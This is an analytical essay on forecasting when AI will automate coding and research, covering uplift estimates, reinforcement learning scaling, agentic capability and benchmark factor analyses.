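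The full simulation starts with AI doing between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026, lets AI speed up research, and slows the growth of labour and compute after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions. AI never automates all of the work, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and the model leaves out time horizons and separate superhuman research taste. Even so, research output in most simulations is between 300 and 3,000 times higher by 2035.

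Automation never reaches 100% in Kwa's model, so Kwa doesn't have to answer the hardest question in the AI Futures Model, which is what length of task AI must handle before a company can dispense with its engineers. But v is hardly easier to measure than the difficulty factor. Kwa based it on other people's models and on asking around, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project. Kwa also thought a test against data from before 2026 probably wasn't feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

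Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift are evidence against very late dates. Suppose AI did at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% (an uplift of 1.6) a year later. If automation continues along the same S-curve, AI will do 95% of the work when its time horizon is about 14 years, far below the 125-year requirement. Kwa thought this should happen before about 2045. An AI Futures Model author then corrected the figure of 1.6, which had come from the model's website, to 1.8. That correction alone makes the estimated yearly rise along the S-curve a third larger.

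The same author doubted that uplift could narrow the forecast much, because people knew so little about its current level or trend. The author also found Kwa's confidence in 99% automation before 2040 implausible. Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than his model. Both thought uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026, after more data became available.

### From time horizon to uplift and revenue

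The first revision still used the time horizon but changed its settings. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, released in April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A new version of METR's tests had shown a faster trend, and newer AI systems had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

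Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, models reach a one-year horizon about six months sooner than a three-year one. The compute requirement fell because his experience of a system changed his view of what a given horizon means, so the requirement is only loosely tied to METR's data.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time horizon had "huge weaknesses" as a way to set the compute requirement. They were unsure what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and company revenue. Kokotajlo had wanted an uplift trend since December. He feared that METR would have to give up measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far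 more to build and to time.

The simplest uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so subtracting 1 leaves only AI's contribution. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, AI's contribution has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

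| Current uplift | Source of the figure | Automated Coder, if AI's contribution doubles every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

These estimates of current uplift differ widely, but the dates span less than three years. METR thought its own figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's figure depends on employees' judgements of their own speed, which Kokotajlo assumed were too high.

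The doubling time has weaker support. An Anthropic survey in September 2025 gave a median uplift of 1.25, and the April survey gave a geometric mean of 4. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) therefore rose 12-fold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newer AI system, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend in general capability. Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The trend rests on two figures that aren't strictly comparable, because they are different kinds of average and the first survey covered only heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent.

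In the full model, the forecaster enters the current uplift, its doubling time and an assumption about how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. These inputs determine the whole automation curve, and the model then calculates the effective compute at which the curve meets the definition of an Automated Coder. If the forecaster uses time horizon or revenue instead of uplift, they set that level of effective compute first and draw the curve to pass through it.

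The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining results from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The forecaster extends this relationship to the revenue that seems right for a company that has just built an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers. Readers of its post added that customers' trial projects and financing deals could raise revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition could hold revenue down even as capability rose.

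All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share one projection of effective compute and their settings were guessed by the same few people. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing settings but might still have favoured their existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift figures.

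The forecasts moved again in November, after METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimates and concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

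All of them now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's range for the overall speedup was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

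METR's report also shows a problem with self-reported uplift. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal AI model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's August rule sets the threshold for an Automated Coder at a 20-fold uplift, less than one doubling away. Yet people still directed the research, and AI mostly worked as their assistant. Either Anthropic was within months of replacing its coders, or staff greatly overestimated their uplift, or the 20-fold threshold is too low. The 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress doesn't show which is true, because research also depends on compute for experiments.

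### Whether uplift escapes the single number

Uplift reflects effects of weak agency that a time horizon leaves out. If an engineer spends the afternoon correcting an agent's work, or rewrites its instructions three times, her uplift falls even though the agent's score on METR's tasks stays the same. If agentic ability is already improving more slowly than scores on exam-style questions, engineers gain less from each new system, the automation curve rises more slowly, and the model sets a higher effective compute requirement for the Automated Coder.

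The requirement is still a point on a single scale. Since August, the model's website has shown the ECI by default instead of effective compute, partly because its developers found the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught". But the model calculates the ECI as a rescaled logarithm of effective compute, set to 161 points in August 2026 and growing by 15 points a year. A system's ECI determines its share of coding tasks, its research taste and its expected revenue, just as effective compute did before.

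A reader of the August post raised a more basic objection, that measurements of how much AI speeds up human coders are weak evidence of whether it can work without them, because a large multiple of zero is still zero. One author replied that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so this speedup is a reasonable guide to how close it is to doing everything. The reader answered that building a component that has already been planned is a different job from planning, setting up and building the whole system. He suggested looking instead at how much coding experience people have at small companies that successfully ship software.

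The model's formula supports the reader's concern. With ρ at −2, unlimited AI labour on 86% of tasks multiplies a team's coding labour by about 20. If the people then leave, output falls to zero, because nobody does the other 14%. High uplift and full automation arrive close together only if AI soon learns the remaining tasks. This assumption is built into the automation curve, which rises smoothly through 100%. If the remaining tasks include planning and noticing mistakes, and AI improves at them slowly, uplift could be high for years before a company could do without its engineers.

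Brendan Halstead, who first contributed his own forecast in August, raised a similar possibility, that AI's technical skill might improve faster than its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) and its "epistemics" (roughly, whether it reasons soundly). If these traits limit what companies can delegate, the uplift trend could flatten even while technical skill keeps rising. He pointed out that past uplift already reflects this problem to some extent. But to represent a flattening, the model would need a second quantity that grows at its own rate.

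The uplift trend also depends on the recent mix of compute and software, which takeoff could change. In most of the AI Futures Model's simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards AGI. If better software raises general test scores more than it raises agentic capability, each ECI point will bring less uplift during takeoff than it did in 2025 and 2026. New uplift measurements would eventually show the change, but a forecast made before then would predict the Automated Coder too early.

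## Why agency could lag behind compute, and why it might not

Agentic capability could lag behind other skills in three ways. It could rise with effective compute as fast as other skills do but stay a constant distance behind, for example two orders of magnitude (OOMs). A forecaster can represent this in an existing takeoff model by raising the compute requirement. Agentic capability could also gain less than other skills from each OOM of effective compute, so that the gap keeps growing. The model then needs a separate curve for agentic capability. Finally, agentic capability could depend on another input, such as realistic practice, so that extra compute adds little until that input is available. In that case, the model has to track the input as well as effective compute.

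### The cost of learning from long tasks

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each attempt. If nobody can score the work until it is finished, an agent gets one score from a ten-hour task, but would get sixty from ten hours of ten-minute tasks. Longer tasks therefore require more compute per score.

Cotra accounted for this in Bio Anchors with the horizon length, which is how much data a model has to process, on average, before a developer can tell whether a small change to its parameters helped. Cotra's definition, quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, measures this in "subjective seconds". One subjective second is the amount of data a person processes in a second.

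Training compute is then the number of data points, times the horizon length, times the computation per subjective second. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so going from a 10-second to a one-month horizon multiplies the compute by 260,000, or a little over five OOMs. As Open Philanthropy notes, Davidson's effective FLOP gap would exceed five OOMs if short-horizon training could automate 20% of tasks but full automation needed long-horizon training. His best guess for the gap was four OOMs.

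Cotra's figure was an assumption. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested a simple version of it. The agent earned a point for correctly naming a handwritten digit. Each digit was independent of the last, so only the latest answer deserved credit for a point. The researchers artificially lengthened the task by having the training algorithm spread the credit over earlier answers too, with horizons ranging from 1 to 256 steps. The undeserved credit added noise, which took more attempts to average out.

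Their theory predicted that the number of attempts needed to reach a given accuracy would be roughly a + b × h, where h is the horizon, a is the number of attempts needed to learn the task with immediate feedback, and b is the number of attempts each step of delay adds. For 99% accuracy, the results followed a straight line closely, though less well at short horizons and for larger models.

Because of the constant, lengthening the horizon can increase the number of attempts needed by less than Cotra's multiplication implies. Suppose a skill takes 100,000 attempts plus 1,000 for every second of horizon. A 10-second horizon then needs 110,000 attempts, and a one-month horizon needs about 2.6 billion. That is about 24,000 times as many, or 4.4 OOMs more, whereas Cotra's multiplication gives 5.4. Hilton and colleagues couldn't say whether the constant is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

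They also found that the best model size grows as a power law in the compute budget. A longer horizon mostly changed the multiplier and had little effect on the exponent. Once the horizon is long, doubling it doubles the compute needed to train a model of any given size, so a lag with this cause would stay the same size as compute grows.

The digit task leaves out much of what makes long projects hard, since it requires no planning and the agent can get correct answers by chance from the start. An agent that never completes a month-long project gets no useful feedback however often it tries, so the training required could rise much faster than the horizon. Hilton and colleagues also warned that rare or noisy rewards might change the exponent, which could produce a slower slope. In their experiments, a model of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on a one-against-one version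 of the video game Dota 2 as on the digits with immediate feedback. They thought the game's longer horizon was a plausible reason.

The usual reply is that skills learned on short tasks transfer to long ones. The jump of five OOMs assumes that every data point has a one-month horizon. If only 1% do and the rest have 10-second horizons, the average horizon is about 26,000 seconds and the extra compute is 3.4 OOMs. At 0.1%, it is 2.4 OOMs. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, which gives immediate feedback, yet Claude Opus 4.5 completes about half of METR's tasks that take people nearly five hours. Hilton and colleagues trained all their models from scratch but expected pretrained models to learn from fewer attempts.

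Developers can also adjust the length of practice as an agent improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, argues for matching the number of interactions to the agent's competence instead of always allowing the maximum. It cites the result about multipliers and exponents as support.

Even without transfer, progress could be fast if the compute required is proportional to task length. Each doubling of task length would then take twice the compute, or 0.3 OOMs more, which is close to the third of an OOM per doubling that recent growth rates imply. The match may be a coincidence, because developers used much of that compute to train models to predict text. But the extra compute that longer tasks require doesn't by itself imply that time horizons will stop growing.

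The disagreement is about whether long projects need skills that short tasks never exercise. An agent may have to notice in the third week that the plan it made in the first week was wrong, and it can't practice that on ten-minute tasks, however many it does.

### How much reinforcement learning can teach

A verdict on a long task also contains very little information. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) before receiving a verdict of success or failure, which carries at most one bit. A model learning to predict text receives the right answer at every token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that this answer carries up to 16 bits at first and about three bits for most of training, because by then the model can predict much of what comes next.

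| Training | Tokens per verdict | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Long reasoning problems, around the time of OpenAI's o1 | More than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The last row is the most relevant to agents but the least certain. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output, and Ord guessed that about a million were output.

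Learning reliability this way takes especially many attempts. A verdict provides a full bit of information only if the agent succeeds half the time. At a 99% success rate, most verdicts are predictable, and the average information falls to 0.08 bits. An agent practising to become more reliable at a task it already does this well therefore learns about a twelfth as much per attempt as one that succeeds half the time.

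Ord himself said these arguments might be much weaker than they first appear. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a developer can raise the limit by giving partial credit. A bit of information about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty internet comment.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord then looked at test scores in charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, 100 times as much runtime compute raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's chart for o3 fits that estimate. Others had estimated that 100 times as much pretraining, the initial training on text, improves performance as much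 as about 1,000 times as much runtime compute. From these estimates, Ord calculated that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. By this estimate, one OOM of reinforcement learning has about the same effect as a third of an OOM of pretraining.

Scaling up reinforcement learning has still been worthwhile, because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute between o1 and o3 raised total training compute by only about a tenth. By July 2025, xAI had published a chart suggesting that Grok 4 used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. Ord concluded in October 2025 that one more cheap jump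 might be possible before the method became too expensive to scale much further.

If he is right, agency will improve more slowly from then on. Forecasters who extend a trend from 2024 and 2025 would be extrapolating from a period when agentic training cost almost nothing.

The evidence for the slope is weak, however. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as fast as an older one with each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs.

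Other research suggests that reinforcement learning can follow predictable scaling laws. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used small training runs in two game environments to predict the results of runs up to 100 times larger. They then trained a record-setting agent for one of the games by increasing compute. However, these results come from games, which provide unlimited practice and a clear score.

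AIME is also an odd test for a claim about agents, since each problem is short and needs no tools. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that a user can often improve performance more cheaply with runtime compute, if the model can do the task at all. But it adds that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of runtime compute, including many of METR's.

Lifland made this point by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, a step he puts at four OOMs of effective compute. At Ord's exchange rates, GPT-4 should need six OOMs more runtime compute to match GPT-5 if the gain came from pretraining, or two if it came from reinforcement learning. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, levels off at a time horizon of around ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 reaches more than two hours. GPT-5 may cost slightly more on ten-minute tasks, but Lifland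 argued that no practical amount of extra runtime compute lets the older model match it on two-hour tasks.

*Beyond The Last Horizon* describes the same pattern more generally. People usually do better on a hard task if they spend more time on it, but an AI's score levels off on tasks beyond its horizon. An exchange rate measured on school mathematics therefore understates what training adds on long tasks. But Lifland's comparison can't show that reinforcement learning was efficient, because GPT-5 also had better data and a different pretraining run.

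Progress at Anthropic has been faster since October 2025, which doesn't fit a general slowdown. METR did not attribute the faster progress to training compute. Better methods may have compensated for the poor returns Ord described, or the returns may never have been that poor.

Agents could remain expensive to run. Harder tasks tend to need more steps, and users pay for every step each time they run a task. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it could cost as little as $500 two years later. Part of this fall comes from training small models to imitate large ones. Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be strong general agents, and that these small models are more brittle than their test scores indicate. The price of agentic work may therefore fall more slowly than the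 price of answering questions.

### Practice environments and feedback from real work

A developer who wants an agent to conduct audits needs many realistic practice audits and a way to score them, and having more chips doesn't provide either.

This matters less if practice in one field also improves skill in others. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Ord guesses that it helps little. DeepMind's early agents reached superhuman scores on Atari video games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn the next. Its Go agent could beat any person at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining on text avoids this narrowness because it covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose. Recent reinforcement learning, by contrast, has brought large gains in mathematics and software, which companies chose as training subjects. If Ord is right, agentic skill will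 arrive one field at a time, as companies build practice environments for each.

That would also weaken the case for transfer from short tasks to long ones, since a long project in a field the agent wasn't trained in is new to it in both length and subject. But Ord offers the idea as a hypothesis, and language models start reinforcement learning with far broader knowledge than a network trained only on Atari games.

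Companies already buy environments and data, just as they buy chips. According to Epoch AI, much of the effort since o1 and o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. Better and more varied practice tasks probably account for a large part of the recent gains in efficiency. As long as spending on environments grows in step with spending on compute, a forecaster who tracks only compute will still get the trend right. The AI Futures Model makes this kind of assumption.

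Part of what an agent needs for practice is computation. Hilton and colleagues give the total computation for a training run as proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where N is the size of the model, Nₑ is the size of a model that would take as much computation to run as the environment, and E is the number of interactions. If simulating an office takes as much computation as running the agent, the simulation doubles the computation needed for training, which a developer with more compute can supply. AI can also help write the environments.

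Neither money nor compute can shorten feedback that takes real time. Suppose a developer trains an agent in 100 rounds. In each round, many copies of the agent attempt a project, and the developer scores the results and uses them to improve the agent for the next round. The 100 rounds take a little over three months if the projects are simulations that copies can finish in a day, but more than eight years if each project has to run for a month because customers or patients must respond. Running a thousand times as many copies would make each round more informative but not shorter.

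Agents for such work would therefore have to wait for another input, and the wait would vary by field. AI research is a favourable case because companies have complete records of their own projects and can score many results automatically. Experiments there still take time but seldom depend on customers. Takeoff models could thus be nearly right about when AI starts to speed up research but too early about when it can run a hospital department.

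### Memory and learning on the job

People become more useful as they learn how an organisation works. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so an agent's knowledge of a particular job lasts only while it can reread the relevant text. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that this inability to learn on the job was a major reason why language models weren't replacing office workers. Familiarity with the work can make people much faster. METR's outside contractors were far slower than the people who maintained its software, and an agent without lasting memory starts each session with the same disadvantage.

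AI systems also need far more examples than people do. Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person learns to play the spaceship game StarPilot well in a few rounds, while even an unlimited version of their model would need 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many. For Dota 2, the ratio was between 100 and 1,000. They called the StarPilot comparison unfair because the person already knew how to recognise objects, while the network had to learn that too. But an employee who meets a problem twice in a career has to learn from two examples, and it isn't obvious that more pretraining compute would enable a model to do the same.

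Writing for the AI Futures Project in December 2025, Kokotajlo said he was generally unimpressed by claims about the limits of current AI, because developers had been overcoming supposed limits for ten years. But he found it plausible that learning on the job and learning from few examples were real limits. He thought there had been some progress on both, though he wouldn't have been surprised if it covered only a small fraction of the distance to human level. He also thought it plausible that the rest would take only a few years.

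His main reply was that AI research might not need either ability at a human level. A company could pool experience from all its deployed agents and train on it, which might compensate for how little each model learns from one example. An agent could keep notes in a large system of files, and the company could update the model regularly or quickly build practice environments for a new kind of work. With these workarounds, scaled-up versions of current systems might automate most or all of AI research, and the faster research might then produce the missing methods.

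The speedup later estimated at Anthropic supports part of this reply, since it suggests that AI can accelerate research considerably while people still direct it. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the people directing the work remember why earlier experiments failed, and an agent working alone would need some substitute for that memory.

If notes and frequent retraining can replace memory by using more compute, agency falls short by a fixed amount. If they can't, agency won't catch up until researchers find a new method, and we can't predict from effective compute when they will.

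### Small gains over many steps

Agency could also improve faster than other skills. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that shrinking gains on short tasks can hide rapid growth in the length of tasks a model can finish. Suppose any error ruins the result, and successive models get 99%, 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875% of steps right. Each improvement is half as large as the one before, so progress seems to be ending on a test of single steps. Yet the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time roughly doubles with each model, from 69 steps to 138, 277 and 554.

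To test this, Sinha and colleagues used a task that required no knowledge or planning from the model. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without an error. Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns. The researchers didn't fit a scaling law because each model family had at most four sizes.

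The models also became less accurate as they went on, which the simple calculation doesn't predict. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models stayed almost perfect over 100 turns if the record was clean, so increasing model size had largely solved the difficulty of handling a long text, but not the effect of past mistakes. One possible reason is that models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a record full of errors is more errors.

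Models trained to think before answering didn't have this problem. With thinking on, Qwen3's accuracy stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right, or they may have ignored their earlier answers, which their reasoning didn't refer to. For the other models, deleting the record helped. A better memory can therefore make an agent worse if it preserves the agent's mistakes.

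Thinking before answering also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, completed at most six, while R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, reached 432.

These results support the view that agency can improve faster than general test scores, but they fit poorly with the single-number assumption. The number of turns grew with model size, as expected from effective compute, but resistance to past errors did not; it came from a different kind of training. A forecaster who had extrapolated from larger models that answered directly would have missed the jump.

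Sinha and colleagues call success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also found that past mistakes led to new ones on more realistic agent tests, including GAIA. But their main task leaves out planning, and every step is equally easy. Steps in a real project vary in difficulty, and a few hard ones can limit how much an agent completes. Suppose one step in every hundred needs a judgement that the agent gets right 90% of the time. Even with no mistakes on the other steps, it would have only a 50% chance of completing about 660 steps.

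## Whether agentic skill has kept pace with general capability

If effective compute determines every capability, a system's scores on ordinary test questions should predict how well it works as an agent. Researchers have tested this by looking for a separate agentic dimension in the scores of many models. They have also compared the growth of METR's time horizons with the growth of compute and general test scores. Evidence about projects that last days or weeks is the most relevant to automation, but it is much scarcer.

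### How researchers extract one factor from many benchmarks

The analysis starts from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A researcher rescales the columns to the same average and spread, then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible and is uncorrelated with the first.

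A large first component means that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

With 12 benchmarks, the first component accounts for 27% of the variation if the correlation between benchmarks is 0.2, and 81% if it is 0.79. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

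If some models do better than their general score predicts on web browsing, command-line work and customer service, while others do worse on all three, the table of scores has a second component with large weights on the agentic tests. Even a table of random numbers has a second component, so researchers count it only if it is larger than random data of the same shape would produce.

If something known about a model's training explained its score on an agentic component, that component would be evidence against the average version of the single-number assumption. The frontier-only version, which concerns only the leading models, could still be true.

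Researchers disagree about how many factors underlie the scores, partly because they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), one team found three factors in the results of 29 models. The largest, which the team called comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variation the tests shared and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Another team found a general ability factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. A study that Zhu cites used a looser rule and found eight factors in 60 models.

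### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) asked whether simple tests could predict how well a model would perform as an agent. They began by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

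They also expressed a model's ability at a task as the training FLOP that a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which is effective compute with Llama 2's methods as the reference. The conversion uses weights fitted to each task, so the same model can have different figures for programming and common sense. Their framework therefore doesn't require the assumption that a single number captures a model's capability, even though one component accounted for most of the variation.

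"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" tested whether scores on simple tests predict scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. It fitted the relationship on weaker models, then predicted the agent scores of the top tenth, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, although these models scored more than ten percentage points above those used for the fit. Scores on short programming problems had a large weight in both predictions.

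That is good evidence for the frontier-only version as of 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 came out. But it rests on three predictions, and even a later version of GPT-4 could rarely finish tasks that take a person much more than ten minutes. The agent test also left out compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't published compute figures for their models.

By 2025 there were enough agentic benchmarks to look directly for a separate agentic dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component accounted for about half the variation in scores, and the second was of borderline significance. The second had its largest positive weights on simulated office work, computer use and a factory-building game, and its largest negative weights on visual tests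 and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

The five models that scored highest on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component measures a model's agentic scores relative to its general capability, so GPT-5 could score near the bottom and still be a better agent than an older Claude model at the top.

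The analysis is relevant to the average version of the assumption, since knowing which company trained a model helps predict whether it will be a better agent than its general score suggests. The evidence is fairly weak because many models had no scores on many of the tests. The analysis filled each gap with the scores of the five most similar models, which may hide some real differences.

Epoch AI's essay offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models with many skills and developers pay to improve them all. The essay treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on agentic coding and its models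 didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though developers might buy such data even if its benefits spread widely.

Agentic skill might rise with general capability because the two are inherently linked, or only because developers invest in both. Scores would look almost the same in either case, and a forecaster could use one number as long as developers kept investing in every skill. But if the link depends on that investment and developers stopped funding agentic training, general scores could keep rising without a matching rise in agentic skill.

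### Newer models and longer tasks

Zhu's leaderboard covers much newer models, and four of its 12 benchmarks imitate paid or agentic work. These include GDPval, a set of professional assignments, and Terminal-Bench, in which agents work from a command line. Zhu fixed the tests and thresholds before looking at the results. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and some of these were the same model at different reasoning settings.

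The four work benchmarks formed no factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen. Zhu then hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. Three factors accounted for about 4 percentage points more of the variation in the hidden scores than one factor did, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 6 points. This held for the linear methods, which gave the most accurate predictions, but one factor predicted better than three when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

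Extra factors also improved predictions of the eight academic and general benchmarks. So a single score leaves out some information, but that information doesn't seem to reflect a distinct agentic skill. The test may be too easy, since Zhu could still use the other three work benchmarks when predicting the fourth. Hiding all four at once would better show whether the academic and general benchmarks are enough to predict them.

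Most benchmarks record only a final result. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead followed agents as they kept improving solutions to research and engineering tasks, for up to 12 hours in one of the two benchmarks it used. The tasks included speeding up software, completing computer-checked mathematical proofs, and writing programs that play games. The study covered 71 tasks in ten categories and ten versions of leading models, with four or five models in each category.

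The study extracted components from 29 other benchmarks to describe each model's general abilities. The first component had positive weights on all 29. The second contrasted tests of agentic work with tests of knowledge and reasoning, a split that the strict version of the single-number assumption rules out. The study then used the components, together with each model's progress in the early part of the tasks, to predict its later scores.

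| How Zheng and colleagues predicted later scores | Average error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One component | 4.86 |
| Three components | 3.18 |
| Assuming that scores stop changing | 3.10 |
| The model's identity, without benchmark scores | 2.66 |
| A separate growth curve for each model | 2.52 |
| Five components | 2.31 |

With only the general component, the predictions were worse than assuming no further progress. This is weaker evidence against a single number than it looks, because the comparison with five components is unfair. With five components and only four or five models per category, the method can fit a different curve to every model, which it can't do with one. Giving the method only the models' identities produced an error just 0.35 points above the best. The benchmarks therefore added a little information beyond those identities, and the results can't establish how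 many abilities matter for long tasks.

### Why skills that grow together correlate

Newer models are better at almost everything, so two skills can correlate strongly even if they have different causes. Suppose developers raise each of two skills by one point a year with separate methods. Individual models scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of half a point, and a model that is above the trend on one skill is no more likely to be above it on the other. If the models in a data set came out evenly over T years, the correlation between the skills is:

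r = (T²/12) / (T²/12 + 0.25)

The correlation is 0.89 when release dates span five years and 0.25 when they span one. The skills are equally unrelated in both cases, so the difference comes only from the range of release dates.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so category made surprisingly little difference. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations. Its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. This partly explains why time horizons correlate highly with other benchmarks, even though current models have different time horizons.

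Zhu removed the effect of time by fitting each benchmark to release date and analysing only what was left over. The first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, just short of the 15-percentage-point drop Zhu had set in advance as the threshold. Release date accounted for about half the variation in the general factor.

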